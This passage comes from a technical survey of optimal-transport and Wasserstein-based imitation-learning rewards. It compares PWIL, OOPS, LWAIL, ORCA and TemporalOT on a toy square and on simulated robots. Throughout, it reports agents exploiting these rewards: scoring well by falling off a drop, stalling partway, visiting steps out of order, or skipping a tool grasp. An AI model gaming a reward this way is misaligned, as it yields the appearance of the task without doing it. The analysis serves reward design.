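The critic must be *Lipschitz*, which here means that the scores of two states can differ by at most the ground cost between them. A plan pairs all of the agent's time with all of the demonstrator's, so for any plan Γ and any such critic f, the difference between the critic's two average scores is Σ Γ(x, y) · [f(y) − f(x)]. Each bracketed term is at most c(x, y), so the difference can't exceed the cost of the plan. Every critic therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, and every plan gives an upper bound. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the best critic and the best plan give the same value.

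*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) interprets the critic as a reward function. The Wasserstein distance is then the largest gap in average reward between demonstrator and agent, under any reward that changes no faster than the ground cost. If any reward between −1 and 1 is allowed instead, the largest gap is twice the total variation distance. A small Wasserstein distance in meters therefore limits how far the agent's average reward can fall below the demonstrator's only if the true reward changes gradually with position. A reward that falls sharply at the edge of a drop does not meet this condition, which matters for the safety bounds in a later section.

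### On the square, a fall scores closer than a detour

The ground cost is distance in meters. For two transitions, it is the distance between their starting points plus the distance between their end points. The four agents on the square get these scores.

| Agent | W on states | W on transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop agent | 0.001 m | 0.002 m |
| Lay-by agent | 0.01 m | 0.02 m |
| Anticlockwise agent | 0 | 1.41 m |
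| Shuttling agent | 0.5 m | 1.35 m |

Matching the drop agent's behavior to the demonstrator's means moving 1% of its time 0.1 m from X to C, which gives a distance of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 m. The lay-by agent's 1% has to move 1 m, which gives 0.01 m. For the shuttling agent, half of its time at A moves to D and half of its time at B moves to C, so 50% of the total moves 1 m, which gives 0.5 m. No plan gives a smaller result, because a critic that scores each place by its distance from side AB averages 0.5 m for the demonstrator and 0 for the agent.

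The f-divergences couldn't tell the drop agent from the lay-by agent. The Wasserstein distance can, but it ranks them in the wrong order. It scores falling as ten times closer to the demonstrator than a safe detour, because its ground cost measures distance in meters and ignores consequences. Comparing transitions distinguishes the anticlockwise agent from the demonstrator but leaves the factor of ten unchanged.

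A designer who knows about the drop can assign a larger distance between X and C. If that distance is 5 m instead of 0.1 m, the drop agent's score on states rises to 0.05 m, five times the lay-by agent's. The distance has to exceed 50 m for the drop agent to score worse than the shuttling agent, or 500 m if the falls are ten times rarer. The right distance therefore depends on how bad a fall is and how rare falls must be for the designer to accept them, and the demonstrations don't show either.

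### Filling the holes one step at a time

The best plan depends on the agent's whole run, so a reward based on it isn't available until the run ends. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, avoid the wait with a *greedy* coupling, which matches each step as it happens. Their method, PWIL, works as follows for a run of T steps and a recording of D demonstrated state-action pairs:

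1. At the start of the run, give each demonstrated pair a capacity of 1/D.
2. When the agent acts, give its new state-action pair a mass of 1/T.
3. Move this mass to the nearest demonstrated pair that has room. If the pair fills up, remove it and send the rest of the mass to the next nearest.
4. Add up the mass moved times the distance to get the step's cost, cᵢ, and pay the agent a reward that falls as cᵢ rises.
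5. Train the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning on these rewards, and restore all capacities for the next run.

The reward formula is

rᵢ = 5 · exp(−5 · T · cᵢ / √n)

where n is the number of values that describe a state and an action together. The mass is 1/T, so T · cᵢ is simply the average distance that this step's mass travels.

The greedy plan matches all of the agent's probability mass with all of the demonstrator's, so it is a valid coupling, and its cost can be higher than the true Wasserstein distance but never lower. Suppose the demonstrator visits positions 0 m and 3 m on a line, and the agent visits 2 m and then 4 m. The greedy plan matches 2 with 3 and then has to match 4 with 0, for an average distance of 2.5 m. Matching 2 with 0 and 4 with 3 gives an average of 1.5 m. An agent that reduces the greedy cost therefore reduces an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, but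 not necessarily the distance itself.

Applied to positions on the square in plain meters (so n = 2), the formula gives a reward of 5 for a step at the right corner, 3.5 for a fall into X and 0.15 for a stop in L. The shuttling agent earns the full 5 for each of the first 50 steps of a 100-step run. By then it has used up all the demonstrated visits to A and B, so each later step earns only 0.15, because the nearest remaining place is 1 m away. Its total is 257 out of a possible 500. Without the capacities, the demonstrated visits would never run out and the agent would earn the full 500.

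In Dadashi and colleagues' tests on simulated bodies, unlimited capacity significantly lowered scores on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah. The drawback of limited capacity is that the reward for the same action in the same state depends on what the agent did earlier in the run, which a policy that only uses the current state can't take into account.

In their main experiments, Dadashi and colleagues compared PWIL with Kostrikov and colleagues' discriminator-actor-critic on six simulated bodies, using up to 11 demonstrations. PWIL ended with higher scores on four bodies, about the same score on Walker and a lower one on Reacher, although the older method learned faster on three. On a simulated humanoid, PWIL scored over 7,000 with a single demonstration. Others had considered this task solved at 5,000, a score that Dadashi and colleagues say an agent can get by standing still. Because an agent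 can score well on the task's reward without behaving like the demonstrator, they also measured the true Wasserstein distance to the demonstrations after each run. PWIL's agents were closer on every body except Reacher and HalfCheetah, and on HalfCheetah the two methods were about equal. The greedy bound was close to the true distance throughout.

Later studies found PWIL less reliable. Dadashi and colleagues had reported that the version without actions produced non-trivial behavior on every body they tested. Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) ran that version in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* and got about 1% of the demonstrator's score on HalfCheetah with one demonstration.

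### Smoothed and partial matching

Chang and colleagues' own method, OOPS, computes a nearly optimal plan at the end of the run with the *Sinkhorn algorithm*, which adds a bonus for spreading mass over many destinations. The bonus makes the problem smooth and quick to solve. The reward for each transition is minus the cost of moving its mass under the plan. Given one demonstration without its actions, the agent reached 95% or more of the demonstrator's score on four bodies and 74% on the humanoid.

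When Chang and colleagues replaced the Sinkhorn plan with PWIL's greedy plan, which gives a looser bound, scores fell by 45% on HalfCheetah, 19% on the humanoid and 15% on Hopper. An exact solver, which has no such looseness, also did worse than the Sinkhorn plan on all five bodies and lowered the humanoid's score by 34%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why one plan trains better than another, and smoothness may help too.

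Too much smoothing makes the distance useless as a measure of closeness. In the extreme, the transport plan no longer depends on the ground cost, and it matches each moment of the agent's run to all of the demonstrator's moments in proportion to their weights. The score is then the average distance between a random moment of the agent's run and a random moment of the demonstrator's. On the square, a perfect copy of the demonstrator would score 0.85 m, while an agent that stood in the middle forever would get a better (lower) score of 0.71 m.

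A distance smoothed this way is no longer sound, since a perfect match doesn't minimize it. Zhu and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem at ordinary settings, where the smoothed cost keeps pushing an agent to change even when it already matches the demonstrator. The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects this by subtracting half the smoothed cost of matching each behavior with itself. On the square under extreme smoothing, the divergence is 0 for the copy and 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28 m for the agent in the middle. According to Zhu and colleagues, many existing methods still use the smoothed cost without the correction. In Chang and colleagues' tests, raising the smoothing to ten times its usual value lowered scores by 11% to 59%.

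Another variant, *partial transport*, moves only a chosen share of the mass and leaves the rest unmatched. This suits demonstrations that contain mistakes or cover only part of a task, because the plan can skip whatever fits worst. But it can also skip a bad agent's failures. If the plan has to match only 99% of the mass, it can leave out the drop agent's falls, which reduces that agent's distance to 0. At 50%, the shuttling agent's distance is also 0.

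### Training a critic

The dual definition leads to an adversarial loop like GAIL's, in which a critic replaces the classifier and the critic's score is the agent's reward. With distance in meters, the Lipschitz limit lets the reward for falling into X be at most 0.1 lower than the reward for being at C, while the penalty for stopping at L can be as large as 1.

The limit is hard to enforce. One option is the gradient penalty from the previous section, which keeps the critic's slope near 1. Xiao and colleagues instead draw pairs of states, x from the agent and y from the demonstrator, and penalize the critic whenever f(y) − f(x) exceeds c(x, y). They report higher rewards than their baselines on several simulated robots from a single demonstration.

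A gradient penalty fixes the ground cost without the designer having chosen it, because a slope is a change in score per unit of straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The penalty of Xiao and colleagues accepts any distance, so Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the dual restricts designers to Euclidean distance is true of the gradient penalty but not of the dual itself. Xiao and colleagues also show that the ground cost has no effect if the critic may use different functions for the two sides, log D and log(1 − D). Their sum is never positive, so the Lipschitz limit holds automatically for any ground cost, and the objective becomes GAIL's.

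Critics used in practice only approximate the Wasserstein distance, and Chang and colleagues cite evidence that they do so poorly. An agent trained with such a critic can still do well, but the critic's final score isn't a reliable measure of how close the agent's behavior is to the demonstrator's.

### Units, powers and angles

Zhu and colleagues call the ground cost the main modeling choice in this family of methods and list poorly specified costs among the main causes of failure, and the experimental results are consistent with this.

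The units of measurement also affect which behaviors count as close. A robot's state mixes joint angles, speeds and positions, and a plain Euclidean distance gives the most weight to whichever has the largest numbers. PWIL therefore divides each quantity by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Without this step, its scores dropped significantly on every robot except Hopper.

Chang and colleagues tried several costs on transitions, with ten demonstrations. Their default is the square root of the Euclidean distance d, and the table shows the percentage change in score from switching to another cost.

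| Ground cost | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | −5 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −23 |
| d² (2-Wasserstein) | −37 | −22 | −12 | −16 | −48 |
| Cosine | 0 | −10 | −4 | −3 | −35 |
| Learned by an adversary | −21 | −77 | −102 | −18 | −98 |

The power to which d is raised determines how much small departures count relative to large ones. A stop at L, 1 m away, counts as 1 under all three powers, while a fall into X counts as 0.1 under d, 0.32 under the square root and 0.01 under the square. Squaring therefore penalizes nearby disasters even less than d does. The square root penalizes them more, but the fall still counts less than the stop at L.

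*Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. It compares their directions and ignores their lengths, so two different states can be at distance zero. On the square, if A is the origin and X lies straight beyond C, then X and C are in the same direction from A, so the drop agent gets a perfect score. Moving the origin changes the result. Zhu and colleagues therefore reserve the name "Wasserstein distance" for costs that are true distances or powers of them, but cosine costs are common.

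They are especially common for video. A neural network, often pretrained on other images, turns each frame into a list of numbers called *features*, and the cost is the cosine distance between two frames' features. What counts as close then depends on what the network learned to represent. These rewards can also be high when the right frames appear in the wrong order, which the next section covers.

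No fixed cost is best in every case. Yan and colleagues compared cosine and Euclidean costs in OTR, a method that uses optimal transport plans to add rewards to recorded runs, and found that the choice strongly affected the agents' scores. This led them to learn the cost from data.

### Learned ground costs

The method used to train the cost matters a great deal. The last row of the table above shows a cost that an adversary adjusts to make the agent and the demonstrator look as far apart as possible. This cost was the worst option on four of the five bodies. A loss of more than 100%, as on HalfCheetah, means the score turned negative.

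Costs that reflect progress through time have done better. To teach a simulated hand to open a door, Dadashi and colleagues trained a network to align the frames of 25 videos of human demonstrations, so that frames from the same stage of the task get similar features. They used the distance between features as PWIL's ground cost. The agent learned to open the door consistently, even though the door's position changed in every run. PWIL's reward is always positive, which favors long episodes, but each episode ended when the door opened, so this bias can't explain the success.

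Yan and colleagues' method, PW-DICE, learns only from recordings of the demonstrator's states, without actions, and a larger set of unrelated runs with actions. It searches jointly for a coupling and an occupancy measure, which must satisfy the same flow condition as that of any real policy. For a small table of states, this is a standard linear program. For larger problems, the method adds two KL penalties, one to smooth the coupling and one to keep the agent close to the recorded data. These make the problem smooth, so a neural network can solve it. The solution gives each recorded action a weight, and behavior cloning with these weights produces the policy.

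PW-DICE's ground cost has two parts. One uses a discriminator's estimate of how much more often the demonstrator visits a state than the unrelated runs do. The other is a squared distance between learned features. Training pulls the features of consecutive states together and pushes those of randomly paired states apart, so states end up close if the recorded runs lead from one to the other.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, apply the same idea to a critic. They give the example of two states near the demonstrator's path. The nearer one has no way of reaching the path, while the farther one does, so Euclidean distance ranks them the wrong way round. Their method, LWAIL, has four steps:

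1. Collect 10,000 transitions by acting at random, about 1% of the practice the agent will need later.
2. Train a network to predict, for any state and any goal, how often an agent heading for the goal would visit each later state. Part of this network turns a state s into a list of features, φ(s).
3. Freeze φ and use the Euclidean distance between φ(s) and φ(s′) as the ground cost.
4. Train a critic with a gradient penalty on pairs of consecutive feature lists, and train the agent on the critic's score, squashed to lie between 0 and 1.

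The gradient penalty still imposes straight-line distance, but in a space where that distance is meant to reflect what the agent can reach. Yang and colleagues tested the effect by substituting other features. All agents learned from one demonstration that did not include actions. A score of about 100 corresponds to a well-trained program.

| Features | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
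|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL's | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| PW-DICE's | 110.6 | 46.1 | 106.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| CURL's | 105.7 | 87.6 | 103.0 | 52.0 | 87.1 |
| None (raw states) | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |

CURL's features place noisy copies of the same state close together and contain no information about which states lead to which. They still performed as well as PW-DICE's features on average, so part of the gain over raw states may come from using any learned features.

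Mazes give clearer evidence, because a wall can separate two places that are close in a straight line. In a medium-sized maze, LWAIL scored 145 with its features and 118 with raw states. With small random shifts to the starting state, the scores were 143 and −17. The agent with raw states had learned the demonstrated route but couldn't get back to it from somewhere else.

Two other results show that a better ground cost doesn't guarantee a better agent. Adding LWAIL's features to WDAIL, an earlier method that also uses a Wasserstein critic, lowered its average on the four bodies from 90 to 53. When a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, LWAIL scored 35, while SMODICE, which uses an f-divergence and no ground cost, scored 44. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that SMODICE changes its settings between tasks and LWAIL doesn't.

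*Align Your Intents* (Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues, 2024) measured what such features capture by comparing states k steps apart in the same run, using features from the same kind of network. The squared distance between the features grew almost in proportion to k. The squared distance between the raw states rose and fell, so a state many steps away could look closer than a nearby one. The paper's method adds rewards to recorded runs, as OTR does, but its cost compares the features of both the current state and a state several steps later. It averaged 81 to OTR's 76 on nine walking datasets, and 71 to 66 on six maze datasets. The gain was largest in one of the two biggest mazes, at 67 to 48, but OTR did better in one of the small mazes.

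How a cost based on steps treats the drop on the square depends on whether anyone rescues the agent in the training data. If nobody does, X is a dead end, and training should place it far from C. If someone always lifts the agent back onto the route, X lies one step after B and one step before D, like C and L, so the drop agent and the lay-by agent tie, as they did under the f-divergences. Counting steps can therefore account for what an agent can't undo, but it doesn't measure what the agent breaks. Bisimulation metrics, which a later section explains, build the consequences into the ground cost in another way.

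For now, Zhu and colleagues advise designers to prefer costs based on the physics or goal of the task, including safety margins, whenever they can write them down. Their survey doesn't rank the methods by performance because results depend too heavily on the task and test conditions.

### Bodies that can't be compared directly

If the agent and the demonstrator have different bodies, there may be no sensible ground cost between them. A two-legged walker and a four-legged animal have different joints, so subtracting one's state from the other's is meaningless. The *Gromov-Wasserstein distance* avoids such comparisons by using only distances within each behavior. Let d_A be a distance between the agent's states and d_D a distance between the demonstrator's. Then

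GW² = min over Γ of Σ [d_A(x, x′) − d_D(y, y′)]² · Γ(x, y) · Γ(x′, y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of agent states x and x′ and all pairs of demonstrator states y and y′. A plan is cheap if, whenever it matches x with y and x′ with y′, the two agent states are as far apart as the two demonstrator states.

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, turn this distance into an imitation reward. They prove that it is zero exactly when some one-to-one matching preserves both the distances and the shares of time. Shifts, rotations and reflections preserve both, so an agent that walks a square of the right size in the wrong room scores a perfect 0. The anticlockwise agent does too, even if the designer compares transitions, because its route is the demonstrator's reflected in the diagonal from A to C. The ordinary Wasserstein distance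 on transitions gave that agent 1.41 m, the highest score of the four.

Fickinger and colleagues also prove that if the agent's world is an exact copy of the demonstrator's, up to such a transformation, minimizing the distance gives a policy with the same shape as an optimal one, though the policy itself may not be optimal. In one experiment, the agent had to solve a mirror image of the demonstrator's maze. It succeeded from a single demonstration because the maze's layout made every policy with the right shape a good one.

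In another experiment, a simulated two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. It learned to run either forward or backward, depending on the random seed. Running backward fails the task, but it has the same internal distances as running forward, so the reward can't favor either. Fickinger and colleagues note that training with several seeds can produce the right version. Someone who knows the right direction then has to pick that version, or the designer has to add a reward for going forward. The distance also doesn't depend on the order of the steps in a run, and Fickinger and colleagues leave versions that account for order to future work.

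## Can an agent score well by doing the steps in the wrong order or stopping halfway?

An agent can often score well despite doing the steps in the wrong order or stopping halfway. Many imitation rewards pair moments of the agent's run with moments of a demonstration and penalize the distance within each pair. Each common rule for choosing the pairs leaves a different kind of failure unpenalized.

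### From one video to a reward

Suppose a designer has a single video of a task and no record of the demonstrator's actions. The usual method has four steps:

1. Film the agent's run, and turn every frame of both videos into features.
2. Compute the distance c(i, j), usually the cosine distance, between each agent frame i and each demonstration frame j.
3. Choose a pairing, which is a table μ in which μ(i, j) is the weight that joins frame i to frame j.
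4. Pay the agent rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(i, j) · μ(i, j) for frame i.

If the pairing is the optimal transport plan, the rewards add up to minus the transport cost between the two videos. The plan depends on the whole run, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards depending on what the agent does later, as Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*.

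The method also works on states instead of images, and on old recordings. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an example, OTR, from the previous section. OTR pairs each recorded run with a demonstration and computes the rewards once. The labeled runs then train an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns without acting in the environment. Labeling a million steps takes about a minute, and training takes about 20 minutes. On a standard collection of simulated tasks, one demonstration was enough to match agents trained on the true rewards.

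### Three pairing rules and how to beat them

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample for each of three pairing rules, in which a failing agent scores at least as well as a successful one. Its examples use small grids, but the square works too. Suppose the demonstration has four frames, A, B, C and D, and the cost is distance in meters.

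Optimal transport gives all frames of a video equal weight but can pair them in any order. The anticlockwise agent, which walks A, D, C, B, therefore has a distance of zero from the demonstrator, as it did when the designer compared states. Zhu and colleagues describe this as treating a run as a "bag of states". To make order matter, the designer has to change what is paired, the ground cost, or which pairings are allowed.

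Dynamic time warping, which engineers developed to align recordings of speech at different speeds, restricts the pairings. It pairs the first frames with each other and the last frames with each other, and the pairs in between can never go backwards in time. The distance for the route A, D, C, B is now 2.83 m. But a frame can belong to any number of pairs, so an agent can wait at an intermediate step without increasing the distance.

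Suppose the agent needs six steps to walk each side. The five steps between two corners match no demonstration frame exactly, and their distances to the nearer corner add up to 1.5 m. An agent that walks from A to D therefore accumulates 4.5 m of mismatch. An agent that stops at B accumulates 1.5 m on the first side and none while it waits. Its last step adds 2.4 m, because its final frame has to pair with both C and D. Its total is 3.9 m, so it scores better than the agent that finishes, even though it completes only a third of the path.

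Fu and colleagues' TemporalOT keeps the equal weights of optimal transport but pairs each agent frame only with demonstration frames within k steps of it. It also averages the cost over the next few frames, so two frames count as similar only if what follows them is similar too. The method assumes the agent and the demonstrator move at about the same speed. If they don't, the equal weights and narrow window make the agent follow the demonstration's timing even when that prevents it from finishing.

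Suppose the demonstrator pauses at A for five frames and then reaches B, C and D in one frame each. The agent needs two steps per side and has eight steps in all. The table uses the narrowest window, k = 0, without the averaging. A dash marks a step halfway along a side.

| Agent | Route | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at once and reaches D | A, –, B, –, C, –, D, D | 6.15 m |
| Starts as late as it can and still reaches D | A, A, –, B, –, C, –, D | 4.12 m |
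| Waits longer and only reaches C | A, A, A, A, –, B, –, C | 2.00 m |

Huey and colleagues also saw these failures in simulated robot arms. An agent trained with time warping got stuck partway through pulling a lever. One trained with TemporalOT opened a door so slowly that it ran out of time.

### A reward for covering the steps in order

Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment. It starts by scoring how well the agent occupies demonstration frame j at step t:

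P(t, j) = exp(−λ · d(t, j))

Here d is the distance between the two frames, and λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. ORCA treats P as a probability. Let C(t, j) be the probability that, by step t, the agent has covered frames 1 to j in the right order. This can happen in two ways. Either the agent had already covered them by step t − 1, or it has covered the first j − 1 frames and is at frame j now. ORCA counts only the likelier way:

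C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and P(t, j) · C(t, j − 1)

For the first frame, C(t, 1) is the best P(t, 1) so far. If the demonstration has J frames, the reward at step t is

r(t) = C(t, J − 1) · P(t, J)

If the reward were C(t, J) instead, the agent could reach the final frame once, leave, and still be rewarded. With the product, the agent has to stay there to keep receiving reward.

With λ = 1, P is 1 at the right corner of the square, 0.37 at a neighboring corner and 0.24 at the opposite one. For the route A, D, C, B, the recurrence gives these values:

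| Step | Place | Coverage of A | of A, B | of A, B, C | P for D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

At step 3 the agent is exactly at C, but it has never been closer to B than a neighboring corner, so its coverage of A, B and C is only 0.37 × 1. Its rewards total 0.39, compared with 1.49 for the demonstrator's route (0.03 + 0.09 + 0.37 + 1).

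Applied repeatedly, the recurrence matches each demonstration frame to one agent step, in order, so that the total distance is as small as possible. The coverage is exp(−λ × that distance). Time warping and TemporalOT add a distance term for every agent step, whereas ORCA counts each demonstration frame once. Waiting at B doesn't help the agent because C and D remain uncovered, and moving faster or slower than the demonstrator doesn't reduce coverage.

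The drawback is that the agent isn't penalized for steps that no frame picks. An agent that visits C, falls into the drop X and then continues to D loses only the time the fall takes. Forward KL had the same weakness.

Huey and colleagues prove that ORCA gives a higher reward to a run that visited the preceding frame first than to an otherwise identical run that didn't. They also prove that it gives a higher reward to a run that moves towards the next frame than to an otherwise identical run that waits. Both proofs compare runs that differ in only one place, so they don't guarantee that the agent with the highest reward performs every step.

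### How the rewards did in training

Huey and colleagues used ten tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They mistimed each demonstration by keeping the first fifth at its original speed and speeding up the rest by a factor of five to ten. They scored each agent by dividing the time it spent in the finished state by the time the demonstrator spent there.

In another experiment, a simulated humanoid had to move its arms into four poses while standing. Each demonstration was ten images interpolated between the starting pose and the goal, and the score is the number of successful steps out of 120. The "threshold" reward in the table counts the frames an agent has reached in order, using a fixed similarity cutoff.

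| Reward | Meta-world, mistimed | Meta-world, original timing | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

Mistiming reduced the scores of all three pairing rules to nearly zero, and even the simple threshold did better. ORCA's average score hardly dropped, but its results varied widely by task. It scored 1.25 on pushing a bottle with a stick, because the agent finished sooner than the demonstrator, and 0.04 or less on three other tasks.

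On the humanoid, ORCA's advantage over plain optimal transport is about threefold. The paper's abstract reports a 6.6-fold advantage over the best frame-matching method, but that figure compares ORCA with TemporalOT, which did worse than plain optimal transport there.

Training the humanoid failed under every reward when the features came from standard pretrained image networks, so the researchers trained a network to estimate the humanoid's joint positions from each image and measured distances between those estimates.

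### Partial credit for a skipped step

ORCA can also be exploited. In the bottle task, the arm is supposed to pick up a stick and push the bottle with it. An agent trained on ORCA alone pushed the bottle directly, without the stick. The arm starts close to the stick, so its starting position resembled the grasping frames enough to earn partial credit for them. It then earned high coverage for the pushing frames.

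In the square, such a shortcut can lose little coverage. If an agent visits X instead of C, which is 0.1 m away, its coverage is multiplied by exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. Suppose 100 timesteps remain and doing the step properly takes 15 of them. Counting only the time spent at the final frame, an agent that does the step earns 85 and one that skips it earns 90.

Huey and colleagues regard the bottle shortcut as a local optimum, meaning no small change to the policy improves its reward, even though a better policy exists. To avoid it, they use TemporalOT for the first half of training and ORCA for the second. TemporalOT teaches the agent to spend equal time on every step, including the grasp. With the original timing, this raised the bottle score from 0.00 to 0.48. The remedy changes the policy that ORCA starts from, but not which behavior ORCA rewards. It also depends on TemporalOT having some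 success, which is probably why it lowered the humanoid's score.

Even ORCA agents that followed the whole motion sometimes missed details, such as lining up the gripper with the object. Fu and colleagues found the same problem with TemporalOT. In one task, the arm moved to the hole as demonstrated but without the block it was supposed to put there. The block was nearly the same color as the table, so the image network's features may have barely captured it, and no pairing rule can penalize a difference that is missing from them.

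### Learning the early steps first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, found another shortcut when a robot arm had to put a basketball in a basket. An agent trained with optimal transport swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket. The same method quickly learned to grasp the ball when the demonstration ended at the grasp, so grasping wasn't the difficulty.

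The agent learned not to lift the ball because of the reward for later steps. While exploring, it sometimes lifted the ball but then dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. These runs earned more reward at the start than moving the empty gripper along the demonstrated path, but much less afterwards.

Liu and colleagues therefore start training with a low discount factor, which makes later rewards count for little, and raise it as the agent progresses. If the agent can follow the first k steps of the demonstration, they set

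γ = 0.2^(1/k)

so that no reward after step k has a weight above 0.2. At k = 10, γ is 0.85, and at k = 100 it is 0.98.

To measure progress, the method finds the nearest demonstration frame for each agent frame and looks for the longest increasing subsequence of frame numbers. For the route A, D, C, B, the numbers are 1, 4, 3 and 2, so the longest one has length 2, compared with 4 for a perfect copy. The method raises k when this length is at least 90% of the shortest length found between any two demonstrations. With ten demonstrations per task, the schedule achieved the best final success rate on seven of nine Meta-world tasks.

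Its advantage shrank in a harder test by Fu and colleagues, who provided only two demonstrations and moved the goal in every run. The average success rates over nine tasks were:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Optimal transport, γ = 0.99 | 27.8% |
| Optimal transport, γ = 0.9 | 35.5% |
| Optimal transport, scheduled γ | 35.9% |
| TemporalOT, γ = 0.9 | 61.1% |

A low fixed discount factor did as well here as the schedule, while changing the pairing helped much more. The schedule doesn't change the transport plan, so the order A, D, C, B still has a transport distance of zero. TemporalOT's lead also depends on timing. When Fu and colleagues sped up the basketball demonstration fourfold by dropping frames, TemporalOT's success rate fell from 94% to 44%. They attribute the drop to the loss of important frames, so the difference in speed may be only part of the cause.

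### Are simpler pairings good enough?

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, ask whether an optimal transport plan is necessary at all. They test two simpler rewards:

- *Nearest-state* reward is minus the distance from the agent's state to the closest state anywhere in the demonstration.
- *Segment matching* divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the agent's run has steps. The reward at step t is minus the distance to the closest state in segment t.

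These rewards were compared with OTR and TemporalOT on 23 sets of recorded runs and on nine Meta-world tasks where the agent learned from its own practice. The scores for the recorded runs come from one learning algorithm, on a scale where 100 is roughly the score of a well-trained program.

| Reward | Recorded runs, average score | Own practice, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 51.5 | 43.5% |
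| TemporalOT | 53.0 | 50.0% |
| Segment matching | 53.3 | 45.9% |
| Segment matching, smoothed | – | 48.8% |
| Nearest state | 52.7 | 0% |

When agents learned from recorded runs, the nearest-state reward did as well as the other rewards. With a stronger, tuned algorithm, the total scores for all four rewards across nine walking datasets were within 1% of each other. But an agent that learns from recordings has little chance to exploit a reward. It can't try a new shortcut and discover that it scores well, and offline algorithms usually discourage actions that are rare in the data. The demonstration was also the best run in each dataset, so the data included good behavior to copy.

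When the agent learned from its own practice, the nearest-state reward failed on every task. Dong and colleagues explain that the reward is high for states from the wrong phase of the task, such as the starting position. The shuttling agent gets a perfect score for the same reason.

The offline result therefore shows that a weak reward can sort existing runs well, but it isn't evidence that the reward is safe to optimize by trial and error. Segment matching did well in both settings. On every Meta-world task, its smoothed or unsmoothed form beat optimal transport without solving for a transport plan. This suggests that the order constraint matters more than finding the pairing with the smallest total distance.

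Segment matching still assumes that the agent and the demonstrator move at the same speed. When their runs are equally long, it pairs frame t of one with frame t of the other, so in the eight-step example it would give the higher reward to the agent that only reaches C. Dong and colleagues didn't test it on mistimed demonstrations like those of Huey and colleagues.

Order also mattered offline when there were more demonstrations. As the number rose from 1 to 20, the scores of nearest-state reward and optimal transport fell, while the scores of the two methods that account for time order stayed about the same. With many demonstrations, a state is more likely to be close to a demonstrated state from a different phase of the task.

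### Rewarding progress instead of position

A reward that works for training can still be poor for comparing parts of runs. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation rewards to decide which of two recorded segments is better, then trains a robot policy to prefer that segment. The starting policies succeeded about 40% of the time on five simulated arm tasks. The table shows the average success rate after training.

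| Reward | Added up over the segment | Change over the segment |
|---|---|---|
| TemporalOT | 42% | 58% |
| Time warping | 62% | 58% |
| ORCA | 47% | 75% |

ORCA's reward mostly rises during a successful run. Summing the reward over a segment can therefore rank a late segment where the arm holds still above an early one where it makes progress. Measuring the change in reward fixes this, because a segment without progress scores about zero. Luu and colleagues warn that their method may struggle with tasks that require the robot to backtrack, since it assumes that good behavior mostly moves towards the goal.

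Other methods learn to estimate progress directly. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from videos to predict how far apart in time two frames are, and uses the prediction as a reward. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), such methods generally assume that progress increases over time. This is true of successful demonstrations, but an agent in training can undo its own work. Some newer models therefore also train on clips with repeated or reversed frames, or on simulated failures, so that their scores stop rising when the agent stalls and fall when it undoes progress.

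## Do bisimulation metrics see the consequences that other distances miss?

Bisimulation metrics capture some of the consequences that other distances miss. Two states are close under a bisimulation metric if the ground cost between them is small and they lead to similar futures. The metric can therefore separate two states that look the same when one more often leads to a fall. But it treats a fall as worse than a harmless detour only if the ground cost does, and in imitation learning the designer often has no such cost.

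Before *bisimulation* was used in machine learning, computer scientists developed it as a yes-or-no test of whether two systems behave the same. Two states pass if they have the same label (here, the same reward) and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this test is too strict, because a tiny change in one probability can make two equivalent states fail. They replaced the test with a distance in work first presented in 2004.

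### Two ledges

For a process with no choice of actions, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = (1 − γ) · c(s, t) + γ · W_d(next states from s, next states from t)

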